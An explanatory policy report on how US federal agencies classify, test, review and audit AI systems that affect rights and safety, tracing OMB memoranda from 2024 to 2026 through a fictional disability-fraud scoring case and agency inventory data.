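# Third-party evaluation and auditing of government AI systems that affect rights and safety

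## Background: the agency, the vendor and the auditor

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives benefits, whom investigators pursue, who gets a job and what care patients receive. They buy many of these systems from private companies. A third-party evaluation or audit is a check on such a system by a body that neither supplies nor uses it. These checks are hard to carry out because the agency answers for the decisions, but the company often holds the model, the documentation and the test results.

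The following case is fictional. A federal agency that pays disability benefits buys software that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Staff suspend payment on any claim that scores above 80. One claimant scores 86, loses two months of payments and asks why. The caseworker can see the score but not how it was calculated. The caseworker's manager has a user guide and a sales presentation with an accuracy figure of 94 percent, but no test data. The vendor licensed the model from another firm, which treats it as a trade secret. Nobody at the agency can explain the score or say how often the software wrongly gives honest claimants high scores.

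The claimant is the affected person. The agency chose the software and made the decision. The vendor is the company that signed the contract, and the model developer is the firm that built the model. An auditor would be an outside party who checks the system and the agency's use of it, but nobody has done that in this case.

Vendors often sell AI that another company developed. Federal agencies commonly get AI through resellers, software integrators and other intermediaries, according to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying large language models. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies.) How much an agency can learn about a product then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the intermediary. OMB's earlier memorandum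 on purchasing, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), lists data collectors and labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers among the companies in the AI market. A fraud score could depend on work by all of them, and the agency may have a contract with only one.

### Evaluation, audit, impact assessment and independent review

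An evaluation measures how a system performs on stated data, and the data matter as much as the result. Suppose the vendor in the fictional case tested its software on 10,000 past claims, 200 of them fraudulent. The software flagged 700 claims, of which 150 were fraudulent and 550 were honest, and missed the other 50 fraudulent claims. That makes 600 errors in 10,000 claims, so the 94 percent accuracy in the sales presentation is correct. But nearly four out of five people it flagged had done nothing wrong, and a program that flagged nobody would have been 98 percent accurate.

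An auditor gathers evidence on whether a system and its use meet a standard, such as a law, a policy or a contract, and reports the result. At the benefits agency, an auditor might ask whether anyone tested the software on the agency's own claims before it cost people money, whether caseworkers can overrule the score, and whether claimants can appeal. A system can do well in an evaluation and still fail an audit, for instance if the scores are accurate but the agency offers no appeal. It can also do badly in an evaluation and pass an audit, if the standard requires only paperwork.

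An impact assessment is an agency's written account, made before it uses a system, of the system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards. The current federal policy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which officials cite as M-25-21, requires the assessment to compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. The assessment must also summarize the data behind the system, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. At the benefits agency, such a document would at least have recorded who decided to rely on the score.

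The same document must contain the results of an independent review, meaning one done by people who were not directly involved in developing the system. These reviewers may work for the agency.

### Checks by the vendor, the buyer and an outsider

Standards bodies classify checks by who carries them out. A vendor's test of its own product is a first-party check. The vendor (or the developer behind it) can inspect the model, knows what went into the training data and can fix the problems it finds. But it also wants to sell the product, and it may have tested it on another agency's claims.

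A second-party check is one that the agency makes as the buyer. The agency has case files that the vendor lacks, including records of which past suspicions turned out to be justified, and it knows the law that governs the benefit. But it often can't look inside the model, and it has a stake in the result because its officials chose the software and may have promised savings from it.

In a third-party check, an outsider such as a government audit office, a university team or a commercial auditor examines the system. The outsider neither sold nor bought the system, so it has less reason to want a good result, although a commercial auditor who hopes for repeat business has some. But the outsider starts without the materials it needs. The vendor has the model and its documentation, the agency has the case files, and a serious audit of the fraud score needs both. Independent auditors therefore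 tend to lack access, and much of the law and contract practice in this field is meant to give them enough access to make their independence useful.

Inspectors general are hard to place among agency, vendor and auditor because they sit within federal agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency head, and they don't run the programs they audit. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Such an audit is in substance a third-party check, because the office neither supplied nor used the systems. But it covers how the agency governs AI, and the agency could make all three changes without anyone measuring its systems' error rates.

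### The federal memoranda

The US rules in this area come mostly from OMB memoranda, which are instructions to federal agencies. Four of them matter most:

- March 28, 2024: M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), governed how agencies use AI and manage its risks.
- September 24, 2024: M-24-18 governed how agencies buy AI, so that their contracts would fit M-24-10.
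- April 3, 2025: M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. It rescinded and replaced M-24-10.
- April 3, 2025: M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, governs how agencies buy AI and is the successor to M-24-18.

These memoranda apply to federal agencies, so they don't cover a state unemployment office that buys the same fraud software. They also exempt AI in national security systems. Nor do they bind vendors directly. M-24-18 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". A vendor owes the agency what the contract and general law require, so the vendor's duties depend heavily on what the agency asked for before signing.

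The rules were also still new in December 2026. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply M-24-10's minimum safeguards to their riskier systems, and OMB withdrew the memorandum about four months later. M-25-21 then gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put its own safeguards in place.

M-25-21 and M-25-22 both appear to stand unamended in December 2026. The White House's list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no title that suggests a change to either. The closest is M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on large language models. OMB wrote it to complement M-25-22, and it lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies were still working from M-25-21 later in 2026. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, issued advice in August on how to apply it. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's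 updated AI policy* (2026) reported that a Department of Homeland Security directive, in effect since September, has new language on sharing AI code and models that follows M-25-21. An amendment in the last months of the year is possible, but there is no sign of one.

### What "independent" means in federal policy

In these memoranda, "independent" means independent of the system's developers, not of the agency. M-24-10 let an agency assign the review to its chief AI officer, an internal oversight board or an office that already did testing, provided that the reviewer had not been directly involved in development. M-25-21 more explicitly calls for a reviewer "within the agency".

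OMB gave no reason for this, but the way the review works suggests one. The review is meant to inform an official who is about to accept a risk on the agency's behalf. The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps in the impact assessment, and the agency must give any comments to that official before the decision. A colleague from another office can do this quickly, and can often read confidential case files without a new legal agreement. The agency must also include the comments in the assessment. If the benefits agency's reviewer had written that nobody knew the software's error rate on disability claims, an inspector general could find that comment two years later and ask who ignored it.

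An internal review has some value, but much less than an outside audit. The reviewer has the same employer as the people who want the system and no better access to the model than they have, which may mean only a user guide and an accuracy figure. The chief AI officer, who must set up the review process, also has the job of promoting AI within the agency. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the April memoranda describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The earlier memorandum, M-24-10, required a review of each system in use at least once a year, overseen by an internal authority that had no direct part in developing or operating it. M-25-21 still requires periodic human review, where feasible, but no longer has a rule about who oversees it.

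The new Homeland Security directive allows one official, the department's chief AI officer, to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected, in comments to FedScoop, that the officer could lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices.

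Federal officials also use "independent review" in a different sense. In its August 2026 advice, the Office of Personnel Management used the phrase for an official's check of the data and logic behind a piece of AI-assisted work before adopting it, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported. Because the person using the output checks only that output, the review shows very little about how often the system goes wrong. The rest of this report does not use the phrase in this sense.

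### Rights-impacting, safety-impacting and high-impact AI

Most of the duties in the memoranda apply only to AI that could do serious harm. M-24-10 had two categories of such AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and the decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect. The effect could be on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities in areas such as housing and employment, or on access to critical government services. OMB's list of examples includes software that screens job applicants and software that detects fraudulent use of government services.

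AI was safety-impacting if its output led directly to an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Examples are software that controls a dam's safety-critical functions and software that drives a vehicle. The action or decision did not have to concern a specific person, since a dam failure harms whoever lives downstream. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, were both safety-impacting and rights-impacting.

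Agencies had extra duties when they used rights-impacting AI, including notifying people like the claimant when its use led to an adverse decision about them. OMB's examples of such decisions were denying benefits and labeling a transaction as fraudulent.

In April 2025 M-25-21 replaced both categories with a single one, high-impact AI. AI falls into it when an agency relies on the output as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

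- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

The trade publication MeriTalk found that M-25-21 closely followed the Biden administration's guidance, which is broadly true of the definitions. However, the definition of high-impact AI no longer mentions the environment. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out that OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer includes election infrastructure or the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The new minimum practices also omit the duty to notify people of adverse decisions, although agencies must still offer human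 review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

A smaller change in wording may matter more for fraud scores. The 2024 presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The 2025 presumption applies only where the AI serves as a principal basis for the agency's decision or action. Detecting fraud against government services is on both lists, and the fictional agency suspends every claim that scores above 80, so its software is high-impact under any interpretation. Its status would be less clear if a caseworker read each file before stopping payment, and agencies and their critics disagree about such cases.

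## Deciding which systems must be evaluated

A federal agency must test an AI system, assess its impact and arrange an independent review only if it classifies the system as high-impact. The agency makes that decision itself, so the people who want to use a system also have a large say in whether anyone has to check it.

### The steps of classification

The agency starts by identifying each use of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. If one office drafts press releases with a language model and another summarizes medical files with the same model, the agency therefore has two uses to classify. The definition of AI in M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people but includes even very simple statistical models. In practice,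 someone in the office that uses the software has to notice that it uses AI and tell the chief AI officer, who maintains the agency's inventory.

An official then asks whether the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect. The definitions in M-25-21 do not include "principal basis", and nobody has set a threshold, such as a share of cases in which officials follow the output. Because the phrase is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", an output can presumably qualify even if the official also relied on other evidence. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

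The official also compares the use with a list of 15 categories that the Executive Office of the President presumes to be high-impact. Besides fraud detection, the list includes medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, facial recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments of people who seek asylum, decisions on benefits and the screening of job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption by having an "appropriate agency official" notify the chief AI officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that finding at any time. OMB can ask to see the finding, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it before the agency switches the system on.

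The agency records the result in its AI inventory. It sends the inventory to OMB at least once a year and publishes a shorter version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to file with OMB by December 22, 2025 and publish by January 28, 2026. They may withhold a use from the public where the law allows it, but not to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. For a deployed high-impact use, they must also answer mostly multiple-choice questions about safeguards, including whether they tested the system before deployment. The questions don't cover the error rate or the name of whoever ran the test.

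An agency must apply M-25-21's seven minimum practices to a high-impact use unless its chief AI officer waives some of them. To waive a practice, the officer must find in writing that, for that specific system, following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

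A waiver takes much more work than a finding that the use was never high-impact. A lower-ranking official can write that finding, it needs no annual renewal, and it exempts the use from all seven practices at once. Waivers are, unsurprisingly, rare. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention any in their inventories. The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department waived the independent review, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

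Outside checks on an agency's classifications come later, if at all. An inspector general can question them, as happened at the Small Business Administration, and so can the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Journalists and advocacy groups can compare one year's public inventory with the next. Agencies also take different numbers of steps to decide which systems are high-impact, according to FedScoop's reporting on their compliance plans. Two agencies could therefore classify the same product differently without breaking any rule.

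### When an official makes the final decision

The most common argument against a high-impact label is that a human decides and the AI only helps. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used it often. Its January 2026 inventory had 205 active uses, of which DHS classified 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The other 46 were on the presumed list, but DHS had determined that they did not meet the definition. For most of them, it gave the reason that the technology supported a decision and was not a principal basis for it. (Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* has slightly higher figures because it counted all 238 entries, 55 of them high-impact.)

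One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use it to find people. DHS reasons that the tool produces only addresses in a standard format, and that officers review and validate each lead before acting. This is a serious argument, because an address is not a ground for arrest. But an officer who goes to a house because the software supplied the address has acted on the output, and if the address is wrong, the people who live there bear the consequences.

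Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that the human-review defense rests on a fallacy. M-25-21 supports part of this criticism, since human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact category. But a footnote allows AI to be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome, so agencies can also accurately cite the memorandum in their defense.

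The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has made the most detailed attempt to draw the line. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, told agencies to ask what in fact supplies the justification for a decision. If an official examines the underlying record and could defend the decision from that record alone, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. If the official merely approves what the software produced, it is. On this test OPM considers four uses in hiring to be generally not high-impact:

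- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of individual applicants, including résumé screening
- checking a case file for missing documents before a final job offer
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate

OPM's reasons are mostly about delay. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr also writes that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Staff who try something new risk being accused of misusing AI, while other people benefit from the faster process. Starr gives the example of a minimum-qualifications check in which AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé and the official considers the whole application.

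Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the memo generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the category, and called the evaluation of job applicants the most striking example. Software that summarizes candidates and makes recommendations about them will probably influence who gets hired.

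The memo's conditions are stricter than its main conclusion suggests. For résumé screening, the official must consider the entire application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. The agency must also establish the tool's accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to rejections. Even software that scores and ranks candidates can stay out of the high-impact category, but only if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. Otherwise the use is high-impact, even if an official signs off on the score. A vendor that will not explain how its product calculates scores could therefore make an agency's use of it high-impact.

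Under these conditions, the software saves officials less time if they read every application in full, but if they come to rely on the summaries, the use is high-impact by OPM's own test. The agency has to classify the use based on its planned workflow, before anyone knows how officials will behave. Finding out would require measuring how often officials overrule the software and whether they open the source documents, but M-25-21 requires monitoring only of high-impact uses. OPM requires agencies to keep each hiring action auditable and plans to cover AI in its oversight of their hiring. Its model form also commits the agency to reconsider if an audit shows that the official's check is not working, but the form does not specify who will carry out that audit or when.

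The memo covers only hiring, states OPM's views rather than OMB's, and gives way to M-25-21 where the two conflict. Still, its test is useful elsewhere. Suppose the fictional benefits agency has a caseworker read each claim that scores above 80 before stopping payment. If the caseworker finds forged medical records and cites them, the suspension is based on those records. If the file contains no reason except the score of 86, the suspension is based on the score. The test deals less well with how claims are selected for review. The caseworker reads only the files the software picked out, so honest claimants with high scores face scrutiny that others avoid, even if every suspension is justified.

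### AI inside ordinary software

A system can also escape evaluation because it isn't considered AI. M-25-21 repeats a statutory definition of "AI system" that leaves out any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. The law firm Wiley pointed out the exclusion in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

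The exclusion is probably narrower than it looks. The definition of high-impact AI refers to "AI", which M-25-21 defines separately, with no exception for commercial products. OMB also told agencies to inventory AI embedded in other systems. It let them report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting email, transcribing interviews and summarizing long reports, but required them to list any high-impact use individually.

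A sensitive use can look like a routine one. OMB's list of common uses includes summarizing a long report. A caseworker might use the same feature to summarize a claimant's 300-page medical file, then deny the claim after reading only the summary. That use could well be high-impact, but the agency didn't buy a system for deciding claims, and a feature that arrived in a software update might never have gone through the agency's AI process.

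In its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, OMB asks agencies to consider how likely high-impact uses are when they set out what they need to buy. This timing matters for evaluation because an agency that learns its use is high-impact only after signing a contract may have no right to the vendor's test results.

### New purposes for existing tools

An agency may also buy a tool for something harmless and later use it for something sensitive. Under the federal definitions, a new purpose counts as a new use and needs its own classification. OPM applied this rule to statistics about completed hiring. Kupor wrote that if an agency later uses them in a decision about an identifiable person, it must assess that use separately.

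Nothing automatically prompts a new assessment when a harmless tool is put to a high-impact use. M-25-21 requires a plan for reassessment after significant changes to a system, but that plan is part of the impact assessment, which an agency has to write only for a high-impact use. A tool that started out as harmless therefore has no such plan. Nobody may check until the annual inventory, and by then the tool could have been in its new role for most of a year.

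Federal policy also encourages agencies to reuse each other's AI. The new DHS directive calls for sharing, which could save money and make more code public. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop he welcomed the possible gain in transparency, but warned that another part of DHS could adopt a model for a different mission. The privacy and civil rights analysis for the first mission might not fit the second. The test results might not apply either, since an error rate measured on one population can be badly wrong for another.

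### What the federal inventory shows

Agencies reported 3,611 individual AI uses for 2025 and classified 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The year before, they classified 351 uses, or 16.5 percent, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The lower share is weak evidence that agencies have become more lenient, because it also depends on how many routine uses they list. NASA's total, for example, rose more than twentyfold to 425, FedScoop reported. The overall growth in reported uses is also uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105 percent and Brookings at 69 percent, apparently because they started from different 2024 totals.

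Following the same uses from one year to the next is more informative. Brookings matched more than 1,000 of them by agency and name. Of those that agencies had classified as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact in 2025 and 32 did not. Eight other matched uses moved up into the category. So agencies mostly kept their earlier judgments, despite the change in the definition. However, nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. The comparison doesn't show how leniently agencies judged the many uses that they first reported in 2025.

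The reporting on safeguards is much worse. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from the agencies' entries, lists only 16 uses with an appeal process and shows that roughly seven in ten agencies gave no answer on each safeguard. The seven-in-ten figure may overstate the problem, since agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and some agencies may have none. Agencies may also have done testing they didn't report, or reported testing that was done poorly.

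Many agencies filed their entries before April 3, 2026, the deadline for having the safeguards in place or stopping the use. FedScoop later asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. The Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others had. Some agencies had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

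### The Homeland Security inventory

DHS, one of the late agencies, posted an update in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the update filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards, but that some of the other changes made the department's systems harder to assess. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the tool's published answers about safeguards. ICE also deleted the safeguard answers for a license plate reader and moved it back to pilot status, which can exempt a use from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. DHS did explain why it downgraded a database of visa applicants, saying that officers use it as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact.

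M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, so an unexplained downgrade seems inconsistent with the policy. OMB may have contributed to the problem, because its instructions for the 2025 inventory include a procedure for publishing waivers but not determinations, and the listed data fields don't include the reason for a classification.

Even a complete inventory entry can reveal little about how well a system works. ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to check a person's face or fingerprints against government records. DHS classifies the app as high-impact and has used it since May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process. By June, DHS had answered the question about monitoring by stating that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO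 Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The department published no results or error rate. According to ICE's entry, Customs and Border Protection operates the matching models, and ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate them. An auditor who wanted to know how often the app misidentifies people would therefore have to ask Customs and Border Protection rather than ICE.

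*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford 2026), published on the website Just Security in October 2026, argues that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards and that the public can't judge the risks of specific systems from the inventory entries. GAO had reached a more favorable conclusion in February, when it found that the January inventory contained the required information. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because GAO checked whether the information was there, and an agency can fill in a field by writing "in progress". Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked what a reader could learn from the answers, and on that question they have the better case, as the Mobile Fortify entry illustrates.

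Auditors have also found errors in DHS's AI inventory. In 2024 GAO reported that the department did not verify whether its entries were really AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not AI. According to EconoTimes, the department's inspector general later compared the internal inventory with the public one and found 66 uses that DHS had left out of the public version without a formal justification.

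## How US rules divide evaluation between agency and vendor

An agency with a high-impact system usually has to test software that a vendor controls. OMB has twice set out what the agency must do itself and what its contract should require of the vendor. M-24-18, from 2024, is the more complete version and still makes a good checklist. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which keeps the basic division but has several weaker terms.

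### The 2024 model

The testing terms in M-24-18 applied to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Contracts had to let the agency evaluate the system regularly throughout the contract, and OMB suggested doing so every three or six months.

The agency had to test the system on data it had defined itself. As far as practicable, it had to withhold the data from the vendor and ensure they resembled the cases the system would handle in use. A vendor that knows the test cases can tune its model to them, deliberately or not, and the model then performs better in the test than in use. For the fictional benefits agency, the right data would be closed disability claims from its own files and what investigators eventually found.

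The vendor had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in a real-world context, either itself or through others acting on its behalf, such as a university laboratory or a commercial auditor. Alternatively, the agency could have the vendor regularly supply results from real-world operation. If practicable, those results had to be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce the tests.

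The contract had to state which tests the vendor would run and how often. It could not prohibit the agency from disclosing how it tested the system or what it found. Where appropriate, the vendor also had to give the agency the results of its tests for discrimination, or an equally detailed third-party evaluation.

OMB accepted that the vendor is sometimes the best party to monitor a system in use, but the agency still had to oversee the vendor and get enough information to judge whether the system complied with M-24-10. Agencies also had to consider the cost of this testing.

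By "independent evaluations" in these terms, OMB meant evaluations that the agency runs separately from the vendor. Most would be second-party checks. An agency could comply with every term in M-24-18 without any outsider examining the system.

There is very little evidence of how well the model worked, because OMB rescinded the memorandum about six months after issuing it. Phrases such as "if practicable" and "where appropriate" would also have given a reluctant vendor many grounds for dispute.

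### What changed in April 2025

The current testing rules come from M-25-21, which covers using AI, and M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers buying it. The last three rows of the table compare M-25-21 with M-24-10, and the other rows compare M-25-22 with M-24-18.

| Subject | 2024 rule | 2025 rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
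| AI that the testing terms cover | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | AI systems and services in general, where applicable | Broadened |
| Contracts covered | Existing and new contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, by December 1, 2024 | Contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and older contracts once the agency renews or extends them | Weakened |
| Testing before the agency picks a vendor | Not among the testing terms | Agency must test the products on offer, to the greatest extent practicable | Added |
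| Test data | Agency defines the data and keeps them from the vendor where practicable | Agency defines the data and should keep them from the vendor | Kept |
| Access for testing | Vendor gives access and time to the agency and to others who test for it | Vendor gives access and time to the agency | Weakened |
| Testing by the vendor instead | Agency oversees it and gets reproducible results, if practicable | Agency monitors it closely and gets reproducible results, if practicable | Kept |
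| Vendor's test procedures | Contract states the procedures and their frequency | Contract states the procedures | Weakened |
| Disclosure | Contract may not stop the agency from disclosing its test methods and results | Contract may not stop the agency from disclosing the vendor's methods or the test results internally | Weakened |
| Results of discrimination tests | Vendor supplies them, where appropriate | No such term | Dropped |
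| Vendor's help with notices and appeals | Contract states what the agency needs from the vendor | No specific term | Dropped |
| Criteria for retiring a system | Not among the testing terms | Agency should set them, where practicable | Added |
| Testing before use | Agency should show that the system works in its real-world context, or not use it | Agency develops tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Weakened |
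| Independent review | Chief AI officer, oversight board or testing office, with no direct role in development, reads the impact assessment and test results | Someone within the agency, with no role in development, reads the impact assessment | Weakened |
| Testing during use | At least once a year, in a real-world context | Periodically, where feasible | Weakened |

The additions are useful because an agency has the most leverage before it chooses a vendor, when a company that refuses to let anyone test its product can lose the sale. The broader coverage also helps when a harmless tool is later used for something sensitive, because the agency may already have the right to test it.

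The weaker terms mainly affect outsiders. M-25-22 doesn't prohibit testing by a university or a commercial auditor, but it describes the vendor's duty as giving access to agencies. A vendor could turn an outside tester away unless the agency had negotiated access for outsiders. A contract can also now forbid the agency from publishing its results. The right to disclose them internally would probably cover the agency's inspector general, but not a researcher or a claimant's lawyer. M-25-22 still lets an agency ask for the 2024 terms, but the agency can no longer tell the vendor that OMB requires them.

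The change in which contracts are covered could matter more than any single term. M-24-18 required agencies to amend existing contracts, including those for tools that only later came to affect rights or safety. M-25-22 does not apply to an existing contract until the agency renews or extends it. If an agency invited bids in the summer of 2025, after OMB had rescinded M-24-18 but before M-25-22 applied to solicitations, the resulting contract may have no testing terms. But M-25-21 also covers existing systems, so the agency has had to follow the minimum practices since April 2026, possibly without any right to the vendor's help.

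The Executive Office of the President kept a fallback from the 2024 policy for agencies without access to the code, model or data. They must test in other ways, such as querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. Giving the vendor the data is hard to reconcile with M-25-22's advice to keep test data from vendors. An agency can reduce the problem by sending the claims without their outcomes and calculating the error rates itself, but it would then need new claims for the next test.

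M-25-21 and M-25-22 are also inconsistent about which uses are high-impact. A footnote in M-25-22 says it adopts M-25-21's definition but changes "a principal basis" to "the primary basis", which is narrower. M-25-21 should prevail, because the footnote defers to it. A contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 could still conclude that a fraud score is not high-impact because a caseworker also looks at the file.

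Neither purchasing memorandum covers AI that a contractor uses incidentally, by its own choice, while doing other work. If the benefits agency hired a firm to investigate suspicious claims, and the firm decided to rank them with its own software, the testing terms would not apply. Under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring vendors to disclose such use.

### Reading the cuts

It is hard to tell which deletions OMB intended as policy changes. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-24-10 with M-25-21 and found that most of the structure survived, including the rule that an agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply. The text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and they think some passages were cut only because they were redundant. OMB also had to explain an unfamiliar process to agencies in the first memorandum, and could assume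 they knew it when writing the second. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) gives another reason for brevity: accountability for AI should follow the existing process for government IT instead of "creating new layers of approvals".

Friedler and Selbst do not accept this explanation for the cuts on discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a rights-impacting system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. M-25-21 still requires agencies to consider civil rights in their impact assessments and to monitor for possible violations of civil rights law, but it does not use the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst consider this an intentional weakening, and point to an executive order, also from 2025, that rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice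 can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them.

They are probably right, and the purchasing memoranda support their view. M-25-22 keeps most of the 2024 testing terms in shorter form but drops the one on discrimination tests. The theory of disparate impact matters a great deal for software because a model can disadvantage one group without being designed to. A vendor may well have run the relevant tests, and the benefits agency can still demand the results, but it must now think to ask for them without a term that prompts it.

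### Who does what in the fraud-scoring case

Suppose the benefits agency invites bids for its fraud software under the current rules. The work then divides as follows:

- **Purchasing team:** judges whether the use is likely to be high-impact, tells bidders so where practicable, and tests the products on offer.
- **Program staff:** put together a set of closed claims with known outcomes, keep it from the vendor and measure how often the software flags honest claimants.
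- **Vendor:** gives the agency access and time for those tests, describes its own test procedures and supplies enough information for the impact assessment.
- **Model developer:** has no direct duty to the agency. M-25-22 contains no general flow-down of the testing terms, so the vendor has to secure the developer's cooperation in their own contract.
- **Reviewer from elsewhere in the agency:** looks for gaps in the impact assessment.
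- **Responsible official:** reads the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk.
- **Caseworkers and their managers:** monitor the system in use, oversee its effect on decisions and give claimants a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

This list assigns no task to an outside auditor. The agency may hire one, but neither memorandum requires it to. The nearest substitute is the reviewer, who no longer has to see the test results. Under M-24-10, the review covered the results of real-world testing as well as the impact assessment. M-25-21 mentions only the assessment, which must describe data quality and the model's capability but need not include the full test results. A reviewer who never sees the error rate can easily approve a bad system because its assessment is well written.

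The claimant who scored 86 is also worse off than under the 2024 terms. M-24-18 directed agencies to identify what they would need from the vendor to notify people and handle appeals, include it in the contract, and consider setting deadlines. M-25-22 requires the contract to ensure compliance with the minimum practices, which include appeals, but it does not require anyone to settle in advance what the vendor must explain. The agency could discover at the first appeal that the vendor can offer only the user guide.

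If the agency already has the software under an older contract, it can at least run closed claims through it and compare the scores with the outcomes. The agency would learn how often honest claimants score above 80, but not why, or what the developer trained the model on. If the agency can't meet the minimum practices and its chief AI officer hasn't waived them, it must stop using the software. This gives the vendor a commercial reason to cooperate, but only if it believes the agency would actually stop.

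### The memoranda as governance tools

Friedler, a computer scientist, and Selbst, a law professor, call the memoranda "intermediate instruments", meaning documents that turn broad principles into steps an agency can take. The steps must be specific enough for OMB to check but general enough to fit very different systems. For instance, the Interior Department uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses it to estimate veterans' risk of suicide.

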